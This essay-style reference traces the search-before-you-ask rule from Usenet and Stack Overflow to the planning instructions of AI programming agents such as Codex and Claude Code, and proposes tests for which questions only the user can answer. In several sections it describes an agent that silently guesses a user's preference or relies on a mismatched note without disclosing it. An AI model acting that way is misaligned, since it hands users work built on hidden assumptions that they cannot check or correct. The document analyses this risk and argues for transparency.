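# The search-before-you-ask rule of technical communities as a standard for AI agents' questions

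## What the search-first rule asks and why communities adopted it

Under the search-first rule, a person should look for an answer in the available sources before asking someone else. Technical communities on the early internet developed the rule for their discussion forums. Companies now give a similar instruction to the AI agents they build, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as file search.

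*How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*, a 2001 guide by Raymond and Moen that many software projects link to from their help pages, illustrates the rule with two ways of asking a forum about the same problem. One newcomer writes, "I can't get the code from project foo to compile. Why is it broken?" Another names the operating system and its version, reports that the project's list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) has nothing about that system, attaches a transcript of the failed attempt and asks whether the mistake is their own. Raymond and Moen expect experienced members to dismiss the first newcomer as arrogant and to think the second worth some attention.

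### From Usenet to the netiquette guidelines

The rule is older than the guide. It took shape on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups whose messages had passed from computer to computer since about 1980. Most of those computers exchanged messages over ordinary telephone lines, so a repeated question cost money at every site that received it. Bishop (1986), in *How to Use USENET Effectively*, described lines that had been busy all day with news, and called the fear that Usenet might collapse "very real". Every new school year brought many students whose questions had already been answered thousands of times. Bishop told them to check an appendix of common answers before posting.

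Such lists had existed for a few years by then. Mary Ann Horton regularly posted answers to eighteen common questions, including what "unix" stands for. Eugene Miya, who represented NASA on a mailing list about space, began a series of monthly posts in 1983. *FAQs about FAQs* (Hersch, 1998) reports that Miya was at least as tired of the answers as of the questions, because people kept replying to the same queries with inconsistent and uninformed guesses, while the askers ignored books and earlier replies. The monthly posts also reached people who had no access to the archives. In September 1983, Jerry Schwarz announced a list of "questions not to ask", which he published on 1 November, according to Living Internet's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) History*.

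A later edition of that list, *Frequently Submitted Items* (Schwarz, 1990), states the economic argument most plainly. Someone who wants a company's telephone number should try the phone book or a library's reference desk, because the network is "NOT a free resource" and a broadcast to everybody costs more than a few minutes of one's own time. It also explains RTFM, "read the manual" with an expletive in the middle, which regulars used to tell an asker that the answer was easy to find.

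In 1993 and 1994 commercial providers opened Usenet to the general public, and newcomers began arriving all year instead of mainly in September. Hambridge (1995) wrote *Netiquette Guidelines* for these newcomers, who had not "grown up" with the network. It is RFC 1855, an advisory memo in the series where internet engineers publish their standards and advice. She suggested consulting manuals, newspapers and help files before posting a question, and warned that those who did not would get grumpy RTFM replies. She also recommended reading a group for one to two months before posting anything, which is a long wait for someone who needs help with an immediate problem.

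In its early form, the rule also obliged the community to keep its answers where newcomers could find them. Hambridge said moderators should post the FAQ at regular intervals. This mattered because newcomers could miss a list through no fault of their own. Miya (2010), in *FAQ on FAQs*, estimated that perhaps only 80 percent of articles reached their destination, and noted that many readers did not know how to search by subject. He called these people innocent. Timo Salmi, who maintained several FAQ lists, told Miya that there was nothing wrong with asking a frequently asked question, since questions become frequently asked only when many people ask them. Hersch allowed newcomers to ask where the list was if they had looked and not found it.

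### The seven steps

In August 2001, Eric Raymond, a programmer and writer on open source software, had a computer that kept freezing. He wrote to the mailing list of the developers of Linux, the open source operating system, listing the dead ends he had already run into and asking what further tests might narrow the problem down. The list members gave him what he needed, and one of them suggested that he write up the exchange as a lesson for others. The resulting guide to asking questions, which he wrote with Rick Moen, spread fast. On 10 September, Webster (2001), in *Eric S. Raymond*, announced it on the news site Linux Today, and Faylor (2001), in *How to Ask Questions The Smart Way*, recommended it to the mailing list of Cygwin, another software project. Raymond and Moen kept revising the text until May 2014, when they added a section on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

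They address people who want help from "hackers", by which they mean skilled programmers who enjoy hard problems. Before asking, such a person should try to find the answer in seven ways:

1. Search the archives of the forum or mailing list where the question would go.
2. Search the Web.
3. Read the manual.
4. Read an FAQ.
5. Inspect the thing itself, or experiment with it.
6. Ask a skilled friend.
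7. Read the source code, if the asker is a programmer.

Raymond and Moen do not defend this order, and elsewhere they depart from it. For Stack Overflow and its sister sites, they recommend searching Google first and the site itself second. Two of the steps have little to do with looking things up. The fifth covers questions that a trial would settle. For example, they tell someone who wants to know whether a certain program can convert a certain file to try it and see. The sixth already involves asking a person, so the list mainly postpones asking strangers.

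They also want the question to show that the asker has done the work and, better still, what the asker has learned from it. Even a failed search is worth reporting, because helpers learn which search terms don't work, and the report puts those terms in a discussion that may later contain the answer. But a single failed search is not enough. They warn against expecting a few seconds of Googling to solve a complicated problem, and against posting every question at once because the first search found nothing or too much.

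The same standard applies after someone has replied. Suppose a helper says that the problem is a stuck "zentry" (a word Raymond and Moen made up) and that the asker must clear it. Replying "What's a zentry?" gives the work back to the helper. In a good follow-up, the asker says that the manual mentions zentries under two options but doesn't explain under either how to clear one, and asks whether the helper meant one of those options.

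### Why strangers should have to search

Raymond and Moen defend the rule mainly on the grounds that expertise is plentiful but time to respond is scarce. Most people who answer are volunteers, and Raymond and Moen estimate that popular software like Linux has 10,000 or more users for each developer. They report that contributors to popular projects have quite often withdrawn their support because useless e-mail had become unbearable.

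Helpers get more questions than they have time to answer, so they choose which to answer by looking for visible effort. A volunteer can't check how hard a stranger has thought, but can quickly see whether the message lists pages read and tests run. Raymond and Moen admit that they filter "ruthlessly" and throw away questions from people who seem unwilling to do their homework. A member of the Linux list told Raymond that his own question got answers because of its form, not because he was well known, and Raymond agreed. One success by a famous programmer is weak evidence for that, since his name was still on the message.

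They favor asking in public because the answers can also help people who have the same problem later. Search engines index the archives of most mailing lists, so those people can find a good answer there, whereas a repeated question adds nothing useful to the archives. To help later readers, they also want the asker to come back and post what solved the problem, and the helper to consider what change to the documentation would make the question unnecessary.

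Searching also helps the person who does it. A keyword search of the archives may turn up the answer, and if it does not, it will help the asker phrase a better question. Cutting a failing program down to the few lines that still fail sometimes exposes the fault before the asker has shown the program to anyone. This reason depends less than any of the others on having a large community.

Because the help is free, Raymond and Moen tell askers, "Never assume you are entitled to an answer." They say an asker earns an answer with a question that gives the community something in return, and that anyone who dislikes these terms can buy a commercial support contract.

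### Objections to the tone and the length

The guide annoyed people who agreed with much of it. In June 2006 Jeff Atwood, who later co-founded Stack Overflow, mocked it in a Coding Horror post, *Don't Ask Us Questions. We'll Just Ignore You*. He counted 10,289 words that a person was apparently supposed to read before asking a technical question. He argued that people who ask clueless questions do not know where to find such a document and would not have the patience to finish it, and he questioned whom Raymond had written it for. Atwood thought that berating users would not improve them, and that developers should build software that tolerates mistakes and steers people gently. In the comments, one reader answered that open source had never been about acceptance by the masses, and another called that view silly.

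*How To Answer Questions The Smart Way*, an undated reply to the guide, objects that it spends some ten thousand words on the duties of askers and no more than four hundred on how to answer helpfully. The writer, who has spent a dozen years in open source communities, "absolutely" despises the guide but grants that it contains good advice on research and on framing a question. The reply points out that askers are busy too. They may have a deadline or have inherited a system they know almost nothing about, and solving the problem is often not what they wanted to do that day. The writer wants regulars to explain the history behind their customs and accept that some of the original reasons may no longer hold. SICPers' *How to answer questions the smart way* (2013) adds that a question may need asking even if the helper can't see why. D'Aprano (2013), a volunteer on a mailing list for people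 learning the Python programming language, reported that he now very rarely sent anyone to the guide because Raymond writes "like a geek for a geek audience".

Raymond and Moen answered some of this in the text itself. They write that they are not hostile to ignorance, only to people who will not think first. They say that what looks like rudeness is usually the directness of people who care more about solving the problem than about making others feel comfortable. They also describe forums that banned all fault-finding, lost their knowledgeable members and became useless. In *Small correction* (2007), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, Moen described the disputed passage as an attempt to explain the extreme bluntness of technical forums. Their brief advice to helpers is also milder than their reputation. They tell helpers to be gentle, to correct a first offender in private, and to point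 to the documentation rather than mutter "RTFM".

These writers base their claims about what drives people away on experience, not measurement. Still, the critics object much more to the guide's manner and length than to its seven steps, and the rule had existed earlier without that manner. In *Emily Post for Usenet*, Schwarz (1983) asked people to read the existing replies before reacting to a message. He also told regulars not to berate rule-breakers in public, because the rule-breakers probably had not realized what they were doing. Stack Overflow later built the rule into its software with duplicate closure, which closes a repeated question and links it to an older one.

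### What changes when the asker is an AI agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to reply to text, and on its own it can only produce more text. An agent is a language model that other software has connected to tools. After the user describes a task, the model writes a request, such as to list the files in a folder or find every occurrence of a word. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes the next request. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model reports that it has finished or cannot continue.

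What an agent can search depends on its tools and permissions. A programming agent can usually read a project's files, documentation and change history, and run commands and tests. With a browser it can also search the Web, and some agents can open the user's e-mail or calendar. Much of this exploration is read-only, so it leaves the user's files and systems unchanged. Most of the seven steps have an obvious counterpart for agents. Past changes and saved conversations serve as the forum's archives, and a project instruction file, which tells agents how to work in a project, serves partly as an FAQ. Raymond and Moen left source code to programmers as a last resort, but a programming agent may open it first.

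An agent asks its user a clarifying question either by ending its reply with the question and waiting, or by calling a tool that pauses the work and displays the question, often with a few answers to choose from. The question goes to one person, and if that person is away, the work may stop until they return.

When an agent asks its user a question, some of the old reasons for the rule no longer apply and others become stronger. The user isn't filtering questions from a crowd of strangers, so the agent has little need to prove that it deserves an answer. The argument that askers aren't entitled to an answer doesn't apply either, because the user set the task, wants it done properly and may well be paying for the agent. A private answer also doesn't help later readers unless someone writes it down. But the user's attention is as scarce as any volunteer's, and a search that would take a person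 half an hour may take an agent seconds. It therefore seems fair to expect more searching from an agent than from a newcomer to a forum, at least when the answer is a fact in the files and doesn't depend on what the user wants.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a spreadsheet export to a monthly sales report. The agent could ask where the report's code is and which spreadsheet library the project uses. Both answers are in the files, so these questions are over-asking, which means asking for information that is already available or would not change the work. Answering enough of them can take the user as much effort as doing the job alone.

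However, the files may contain nothing about whether the accounts department wants sales before or after refunds. An agent that builds the export on one of these without telling the user is guessing silently. Raymond and Moen had little reason to worry about this error, because a forum member who searches, finds nothing and guesses wrong mostly spoils their own work. When an agent guesses wrong, it spoils the user's work, and the user may not find out until the accounts department has sent the figures on.

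## What Stack Overflow's experience shows about copying the rule

Programmers have posted about 24 million questions on Stack Overflow since it opened to the public in 2008. The company releases the posts, votes and closures as data, so researchers can check how the search-first rule worked in practice. A business that tells its AI agent to search before asking applies the rule in a very different setting, and may copy some of its faults too.

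### How the site enforces the rule

While someone types a new question, Stack Overflow lists older questions with similar titles. The asker can open them and perhaps find the answer, or ignore the list and post anyway.

Other users then vote the question up or down. One stated reason for a downvote is that the question shows no research effort. Each downvote takes two points off the asker's reputation, a score that rises when others upvote their posts. Users with at least 15 points can also flag other people's questions as duplicates, and those with more than 3,000 can vote to close them (Ahasanuzzaman, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, *Mining Duplicate Questions in Stack Overflow*, 2016).

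Anyone who votes to close a question as a duplicate has to name the older question, and the software posts a comment that links to it. Three votes close the question. The company used to require five, but it tried three for thirty days and found that both closing and reopening worked more efficiently. A moderator or a user with a gold badge in the question's subject can close a duplicate alone. The asker can also close it by agreeing that the older question answers theirs.

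A question closed as a duplicate stays on the site with a notice linking to the earlier question, but nobody can add new answers to it. Users normally can't close a question as a duplicate of one that has no good answer, since the purpose is to lead the asker to an answer. An asker who disagrees can edit the question to explain how it differs and submit it for review, and users with the power to close questions can vote to reopen it. A single duplicate carries no automatic penalty, but several in a short time tend to attract downvotes, which can eventually limit the asker's ability to post.

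Users close questions for other reasons too, such as being off topic or too broad, but duplication is the most common. It accounted for about 53 percent of closed posts, according to a 2019 study by Abric, Clark and colleagues, *Can Duplicate Questions on Stack Overflow Benefit the Software Development Community?*

### How much research is enough

Stack Overflow's users have never settled how much searching an asker should do first. On Physics Stack Exchange, a sister site, *what counts as sufficient prior research when asking a question* gives one of the more concrete answers. It recommends that askers think about what they already know, narrow the question to a specific concept, type the question's title into a search engine, check at least the top five to ten results, and then try other combinations of words. Its general rule is much more demanding. Before asking, people should "do anything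 else you can think of that might get you the answer," and nobody could be sure of having done that.

Jon Skeet, one of Stack Overflow's best-known contributors, focused more on the question itself than on the work behind it. In *stack overflow culture*, Skeet (2018) described a good question as one that is readably formatted and, where appropriate, includes a minimal example that demonstrates the problem. He contrasted this with questions that only link to a photo of a homework assignment. He argued that experience helps people write good questions but isn't required.

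Other users reject the demand for visible effort altogether. In *How does "proof of effort" make a question better?*, a user who sometimes posts a question together with its answer complains of downvotes for lack of research. The user expects other people to run into the same problem and wants to save them time, and thinks the downvotes come from experts rather than from people searching the site for solutions. This is a good objection, because someone who arrives from a search engine two years later doesn't care how long the asker struggled. A failed test that rules out one cause is still useful to that reader.

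### When an older answer is close enough

Users also have to decide how similar two questions must be to count as duplicates, since word-for-word copies are rare. The usual standard is whether a reasonable person could work out the answer to the new question from the answers to the old one. If the two differ only in some numbers or variable names, the new one is a duplicate. Questions whose connection would take a detailed explanation are related but not duplicates, and the new one should stay open.

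This is harder to apply than it sounds, because the people who vote already know the answer. They can see that two problems have the same cause, while the asker may not recognize the older question as relevant even after reading it. Two questions can also share an answer without being duplicates. Monica Cellio, commenting on *What are duplicate questions?*, a page of the rival question-and-answer network Codidact, pointed out that "reinstall the operating system" could solve both an audio driver problem and a startup problem. She would call two questions duplicates only if they need the same answer with the same explanation.

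Chains of duplicates cause a further problem. Suppose a user asks how to multiply two numbers and display the result. Voters close the question as a duplicate of one about multiplication, where an answer also mentions displaying results. Later, other voters close the multiplication question as a duplicate of a general one about arithmetic. Each link looked reasonable at the time, but the first user now ends up at a page that has nothing about displaying results.

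### Why people ask questions that already have answers

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues studied why people kept posting duplicate questions although the site told them to search. They randomly sampled 600 of the 130,888 questions that users had closed as duplicates between August 2008 and September 2014, taking 100 from each year from 2009 to 2014. Two of the researchers separately compared each one with the older question it duplicated, settled their disagreements by discussion, and assigned it a single most likely cause.

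| Likely cause of the duplicate | Share of the 600 |
|---|---|
| The asker did not search first | 35.5% |
| The asker did not know what was causing the problem | 19.0% |
| The titles of the two questions did not match | 17.0% |
| The older question was too brief to understand | 12.0% |
| The same task came up in a different kind of program | 7.0% |
| The asker did not know the technical term | 5.5% |
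| The older question was long and hard to follow | 4.0% |

By this count, almost two thirds of the duplicates had a cause other than failure to search. One asker wanted to save objects to a file and read them back later, but did not know that Java programmers call this serialization and so did not recognize the existing answer. Another overlooked an answered question that was 73 lines long with a lot of code, posted a new one, and waited almost six hours for someone to link to the original. A third had found the older question and said so, but thought it too imprecise to be useful and wrote a better one with screenshots.

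The researchers could not see whether anyone had searched. They inferred it from signs such as an older question with nearly the same title, so the 35.5 percent rests on their judgment. They made a firmer measurement by testing the site's own search on known duplicates in six programming languages. The older question appeared among the first ten results for only 22 to 27 percent of them. An experimental program that Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues wrote for the purpose found it for 39 to 60 percent. The test understates how well the site's search works, because people whose search succeeds never post a duplicate and so are missing from the data. Even so, many of these askers could have searched as the rule requires and still found nothing.

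Users were also slow to link duplicates to the older question. Almost 65 percent of duplicates stayed open for more than a day, and users closed only 29 percent within ten hours. In the site's early years, the median question got an answer in about 11 minutes. For a programmer with a deadline, posting a repeated question could easily be quicker than reading through old ones, and most of the burden fell on other people.

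### Who asks them, and what the repeats are worth

Regular users often blame duplicates on newcomers. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues found support for this: people with fewer than 100 reputation points posted one duplicate for about every six questions, and those with more than 10,000 posted one for every 270. But they seem to have used people's reputation when the data came out, by which time anyone who had stayed and contributed would have gained points. Abric and colleagues instead worked out each asker's reputation when the question was posted. The median was 5 points for both duplicates and other questions, and the overall difference was negligible. Experience in asking mattered more than reputation. The median person who posted a duplicate had previously asked 22 fewer questions than the median person who posted an original.

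Abric and colleagues also compared the wording of duplicate questions and their answers with that of the originals. They scored each pair from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for identical texts, giving rare words more weight. Duplicate questions averaged 0.204 and their answers 0.233, against about 0.01 for random pairs on the same subjects. Even when two questions were nearly identical, scoring between 0.8 and 0.9, the median score for their answers was only 0.363. About 9 percent of duplicates drew more views than the original, despite being closed.

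They concluded that duplicates often add something, and recommended that the site revise its policy to account for the benefits of leaving them open. The wording scores are weak support for that conclusion, because two people can recommend the same fix in different words and score low. The scores show that explanations vary, which may help a reader who didn't follow the first one, but they don't show that the solutions vary. The page views are better evidence, because some duplicates evidently use the words people type into search engines when the originals don't.

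Defenders of closure accept that point but draw a different conclusion. Codidact's *What are duplicate questions?* describes duplicates as signposts. Codidact deletes exact copies and poor duplicates, but keeps those that offer another way to find the same answers. It closes these so that all the answers collect in one place. If each duplicate had its own answers, readers would have to compare several pages, and a correction on one would not appear on the others. This seems right as long as somebody maintains the page that the duplicates link to. Codidact tells readers to mark outdated answers but admits that it has no system yet for dealing with them.

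Closing a question also implies to its author that something was wrong with it. Another Codidact page, *Let's improve how we handle duplicates*, proposes separating duplicates from closure, because a duplicate question is often clear and complete. Askers ought to be glad to learn that an answer already exists, but a closure can leave them feeling judged.

### What closure does to newcomers

Ericson (2018), an employee who worked with the site's community, modeled which experiences led first-time askers to ask another question. Answers encouraged them about twice as much as downvotes discouraged them. Having a question closed discouraged them more than a single downvote did. Ericson suggested this may be because a closed question is less likely to be answered and probably attracts more downvotes. He did not separate duplicates from other closures. Someone who gets a link to a good answer may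 not need to return, so the effect of duplicate closure alone could be smaller, or could partly reflect satisfied askers.

Research on Wikipedia suggests that rejecting a newcomer's work can drive them away even when the rejection is correct. Experienced editors there often revert, or undo, newcomers' edits. According to *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl found in 2011 that reverts significantly reduced the number of newcomers who stayed, even when the reverts were justified. Editing an encyclopedia is different from asking for help, but in both cases a stranger rejects someone's early contribution.

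How users react when their question is closed may depend on how well they know the rules. Ahmed, Farhat and colleagues (2022) analyzed these reactions and found that guidelines mattered more for predicting them than specific help with writing the question.

### The collapse in questions

Stack Overflow now receives very few questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives yearly totals from the site's public database: 2.18 million in 2016, 1.34 million in 2022, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025. Programmers asked fewer questions in all of 2025 than in an average month of 2016. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports fewer than 1,000 questions in September 2026, compared with about 207,000 in March 2014, the peak month. Monthly counts vary somewhat depending on when the database is queried. They also exclude deleted questions,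 and questions from older months have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall is probably steeper.

People usually blame Stack Overflow's collapse on either its treatment of askers or AI assistants. The treatment was an old problem. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 percent of which were closed, got no response or were downvoted without explanation. When KIberblick's figures circulated on the forum Hacker News in October 2026, many commenters still blamed quick closures, duplicate notices and a harsh tone toward beginners. Others replied that the collapse came only with AI.

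The timing supports the second group on the size of the fall. Between 2016 and 2022, with the closing system in full use, the yearly total dropped by about 39 percent. In the three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it dropped by a further 92 percent. When traffic fell by 14 percent in April 2023, the company told The Pragmatic Engineer that the likely cause was developers trying the new GPT-4 model (*Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?*). Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who used AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025. In the 2026 survey, 64 percent said they visited the site less often for simple questions, according to a company statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The company surveys people it can still reach, so it may well miss many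 who have left.

The two explanations also work together. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* observes that ChatGPT is faster, learned from the site's own answers, and is polite, unlike the site's moderators. People who disliked having their questions closed could now ask ChatGPT instead.

*Friendliness Of Stack Overflow Towards Newbies* (2022) gives a more favorable account of the early decline. It suggests that the archive had become good enough for most newer members to find what they needed without posting. If so, part of the fall before 2022 happened because the search-first rule was working as intended. This explanation can hardly account for the much faster fall afterward, since the archive did not suddenly improve.

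Experts have been leaving too. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate after ChatGPT appeared, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). The search-first rule was designed to protect the time of scarce experts, but it did not keep them on the site after the askers left.

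### A crowd of volunteers and one user

Stack Overflow's penalties, downvotes and closures, gave askers a reason to search first. Without them, an asker could save half an hour by taking a few minutes from each of several strangers, and no single stranger could stop it. An agent's user can stop unwanted questions more simply, by telling the agent not to ask them. But a volunteer who is tired of a question can scroll past and leave it to someone else, while the user has no one else to leave it to and so has to deal with every needless question.

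Stack Overflow also has several people judge whether a question is a duplicate. Normally three users compare it with the older question, and the asker can contest the result. With an agent, one model generates the question, finds an older answer and judges that answer sufficient. The user often sees none of this, so nobody can contest a wrong match.

Suppose the agent that is unsure how to treat refunds in the monthly sales export finds a two-year-old note in the project's files saying that the accounts department wanted the annual report to show sales after refunds. The note looks like a match, as a question with a similar title can on Stack Overflow, and the agent might build the export on it. If the agent's final message names the note, the user can see within seconds that it concerned a different report. The link in a duplicate notice lets the asker make the same kind of check, and it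 may be the most valuable part of the system for agents.

### Effort, entitlement and the archive

An agent doesn't have to prove its effort to get an answer, so a list of forty folders it searched would only give the user more to read. The useful findings are those that narrow the question, such as that the sales database stores refunds in a separate column and could produce a total before or after refunds. Skeet's minimal example also helped volunteers by narrowing the question.

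The advice to do everything one can think of before asking is also riskier for an agent than for a physics student. A student stops when tired or bored, but an agent can keep opening files for hours at the user's expense.

The case for closing duplicate questions rests largely on keeping a public archive tidy, and a private conversation with an agent has no such archive. But the problem that closure was meant to solve can return inside a company. KIberblick describes teams in which five people ask their own agents the same question and get five slightly different answers, none of which the others see. It recommends recording anything that took more than five minutes to find out, in a wiki or a project file that agents read. Such a note gives the team a shared answer, as the older question did on Stack Overflow, but it lacks the votes and comments that warned readers when an answer had stopped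 working. Slashdot reports that Stack Overflow is also testing a public exchange, Stack Overflow for Agents, where agents share what they have learned and verify solutions.

### Fast search and the risk of guessing

Several causes of duplicates should affect an agent much less than a person. An agent can search every time, read a 73-line question in seconds, and recognize that saving objects to a file is serialization. The three causes these abilities address made up 45 percent of the sample. Mismatched titles matter less to an agent that opens the pages behind them, and an agent can often run a test to find out what is causing an error. These differences strengthen the case for expecting more searching from an agent than from a newcomer.

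However, every question in the duplicate studies had, by definition, already been answered. The studies therefore show how people miss existing answers, but nothing about questions whose answers nobody has written down. If the accounts department has never told anyone how it wants refunds treated in the monthly report, better search won't help the agent find the answer.

People and agents also react differently to a rule that discourages questions. A newcomer who feels unwelcome on Stack Overflow leaves, and since 2022 has usually been able to ask a chatbot instead. The site loses a question, and anyone can see the loss in the monthly count. An agent told not to bother the user still has to complete its task, and it may guess instead of asking. The user sees fewer questions and may mistake that for an improvement. Stack Overflow's data cannot show how often this would happen, because people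 who give up on a question there don't hand in finished work to someone who relies on it. But the risk is a reason not to copy the site's penalties or judge an agent by how seldom it asks.

Stack Overflow's test for a near match is worth copying. An older answer will do if a reasonable person could get from it to the new one by changing a detail. In the sales report, a file showing which spreadsheet library the project already uses passes that test for the new export. The note about refunds in the annual report fails it, because the accounts department would have to decide how to get from the annual figures to the monthly ones. For agents, the rule should also require mentioning a near match that fails the test, so the agent should mention the note when it asks about refunds.

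## Sorting the unknown: what can be looked up and what only the user can answer

For the sales report, the agent can look up the spreadsheet library but not how the accounts department wants refunds treated. An agent that sorts its unknowns first avoids a needless question about the library and a long, pointless search about the refunds. In January 2026 OpenAI put this distinction into the instructions for Codex, its programming agent.

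### How the instructions for Codex changed

Companies steer their agents partly with a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI's Codex gets extra instructions in Plan mode, where it studies a project and questions the user without changing anything. It then produces a plan detailed enough for another engineer or agent to carry out. Codex is developed in public, so outsiders can compare successive versions of these instructions. OpenAI's staff changed them at least seven times between 19 and 30 January.

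On 19 January, *Feat: plan mode prompt update* (Rao, 2026) added instructions on using a tool for asking the user questions. For the next few days, the search-first rule covered every question. Codex had to investigate quickly before using the tool, and could then ask only if it was "genuinely blocked" on a decision that would materially change the plan and that exploration could not settle.

OpenAI's *prompt (#9777)*, from the following week, replaced this with two types of uncertainty. The first is discoverable facts about the project or system, such as where a particular server's code is or which settings file controls a time limit. Codex must still search for these before asking. The second is preferences and trade-offs, which concern what the user wants from the product and the engineering. Codex should ask about these early, because the files often don't contain the answer, and it should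 not silently assume a preference when several approaches would work.

This change corrected a fault in the older text. Suppose Codex could build the sales export quickly with a few shortcuts, or more slowly in a form that other reports could reuse. Under the older text, it first had to search for an answer that no file contained. It still could not ask the user after searching, because it could pick either option and continue, so it was not blocked. Under the new text, it should ask even when it could assume a default, unless the user has said something like "Use your best judgement."

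OpenAI's staff were less settled on how much Codex should ask. The version that introduced the two types called for "fewer, better questions". A rewrite (#9877) cut the instructions from 221 lines to 41 and told Codex to "Ask a lot, but never ask trivia", in batches of four to ten questions. It also dropped an explicit rule that, when a search produced a single best match, Codex should proceed with it and record it as an assumption. This probably made little practical difference, because Codex could still ask about a fact only if it had found several plausible candidates, if it had found nothing and needed a missing name or piece of context, or if the uncertainty was really about what the user intended. By the time of OpenAI's *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*, the staff had removed the minimum of two searches and banned any question that Codex could answer from its environment.

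The instructions on what Codex may do to find an answer also changed. On 26 January, *prompt (#9928)* (Ibrahim, 2026) forbade Codex to change or execute anything while planning. Read literally, that ruled out running the project's tests, so Codex could not learn anything that only a trial would reveal. Within days, OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)* allowed any action that gathers information without editing the project's own files, including tests and builds that leave temporary files behind. In doubtful cases, Codex should consider whether the action is "doing the work" or "planning the work". Codex can therefore follow Raymond and Moen's advice to try a program and see, within the limits of read-only exploration.

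By then OpenAI had also made exploration the first phase of planning, and the same version gave that phase the heading "explore first, ask second". On 30 January, *plan mode* (Baumann, 2026) added that Codex must make at least one targeted exploration before asking any question, unless it has no project to look at. The search-first rule therefore covered preferences again. This fits a little awkwardly with the instruction to ask about preferences early, which remained in the text. The two are compatible if "early" means before designing anything and the first exploration is meant to find out what the choices are.

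OpenAI gives little evidence for any of these changes. Several have no explanation, only the blank form's placeholder text, which is meant to be replaced with "a detailed and high quality description". Baumann gives reasons, mainly that Codex and the user should agree on a direction before Codex drafts a long plan. He also reports checking by hand that the new version explored first. His check shows that Codex followed the wording, but not that users got better plans or fewer needless questions.

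### How other agents' instructions compare

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that runs on its Claude models. Anthropic does not publish the system prompt, but parts of it are visible while the program runs, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). In December 2025, the programmer Ronacher (2025) quoted the planning instructions. The first phase aimed to understand the request "by reading through code and asking them questions", but the wording did not specify which came first. A June 2026 release made the order clearer. *Claude Code System Prompts*, an index of prompts that the software company Piebald extracts from each release, lists a short instruction that encourages a brief read-only investigation before any clarification question.

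Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* also separates requests for permission from clarifying questions. Claude needs permission to use a tool that the settings do not approve automatically, and it may ask a clarifying question when a task has several valid approaches. The software around Claude stops it for permission whether or not Claude recognizes a need to ask, but a clarifying question depends on Claude recognizing that it doesn't know something.

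Zed, an open-source code editor with a built-in agent, publishes its system prompt under the joking title *Leaked Prompts*. The prompt tells the agent to ask only when the information is "genuinely unavailable from the project" or when going ahead without clarification would be risky. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, tells its own command-line agent in *ASK_USER_SYSTEM_PROMPT* to use its question tool sparingly, and never for something it can answer from the available context.

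All of these instructions rule out asking about the spreadsheet library and permit asking about refunds. They differ on choices where either option is reasonable, such as the quick export or the reusable one. Codex should ask in Plan mode. Zed's agent would have to judge whether picking one is risky, and LangChain's agent would have to judge whether it "genuinely" needs the answer, so a confident agent may well not ask.

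Part of the difference comes from the setting. A user who turns on Plan mode has chosen to talk before any work starts, while Zed's instructions cover the whole job. OpenAI is also stricter about questions outside Plan mode. Soon after the January changes, Cunningham's *Improve Default mode prompt* (2026) limited the question tool to Plan mode. For OpenAI's late-2026 models, the company's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests a prompt that has the agent stop to clarify only for a significant change in scope, a concrete block, a decision the user needs to resolve, or an irreversible or destructive action.

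What an agent can look up also depends on its tools. Claude Code at first received extracts from a prepared index of the project, and Anthropic later gave it a tool to search the files itself. Within a year it went from barely being able to gather its own context to following references through several layers of files, according to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026). Some questions that were reasonable for an early version to ask may therefore be unnecessary now, because the current version can find the answers itself.

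### Six kinds of user-only question

An agent needs more from its user than preferences and trade-offs. OpenAI's instructions also let Codex ask for a missing name or for context from outside the project, but they treat these as discoverable facts that Codex has failed to discover. If the information was never in the files, a better search would not have found it. OpenAI's two types also omit permission and access. A fuller list has six kinds, and a question can belong to more than one.

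Goals and preferences are what the user wants from the work. In OpenAI's instructions, these include who will use the result, what would count as success and what is out of scope. For the sales report, the agent might ask whether the export should list every sale or only the monthly totals. Both are easy to build, and the accounts department could need either.

In a trade-off, each option has a drawback, and somebody has to choose which one to accept. Suppose a file takes two minutes to build on request, while a copy prepared overnight opens at once but leaves out today's sales. The agent can measure the build time but not how much the accounts department minds waiting, so it should tell the user the build time when it asks them to choose.

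Permission concerns things the agent can do but perhaps should not, such as e-mailing a trial export to the accounts department. Zed's agent, for example, is not allowed to save its changes to the project's permanent history unless the user explicitly asks. The user may have reasons to refuse that aren't in any file, such as the accounts department having complained about half-finished reports before.

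Access is a password, key or account that the agent needs but does not have. The agent often needs permission as well, but the two are separate. A user who has told the agent to read the sales database may still have to supply a login. Zed's agent should tell the user when an outside service requires a key.

Unrecorded knowledge consists of facts that somebody knows but nobody has written down where the agent can read them. For example, the accounts department may be about to switch to software that cannot open the current type of file. This is a matter of fact, not of what the user wants, and the user may know it only because a colleague mentioned it at lunch.

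The last kind is a contradiction between the user's statements. A user might ask for an export that exactly matches the on-screen report and also ask to leave out canceled orders, which the report includes. The agent can show that the two requests conflict, but only the user can decide which one to give up. A conflict between the user and the files is often easier to resolve. If the user names one spreadsheet library and the program loads another, the agent can check the code.

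### The two-users test

The following test is this reference's own proposal, not taken from any company's instructions. The agent imagines two users who have made the same request in the same words, and whose files, documentation, saved conversations and everything else it may read are identical. If the two users could rightly give different answers to a question, the question is for the user. Otherwise, the answer is a discoverable fact, and the agent should look for it or run a test.

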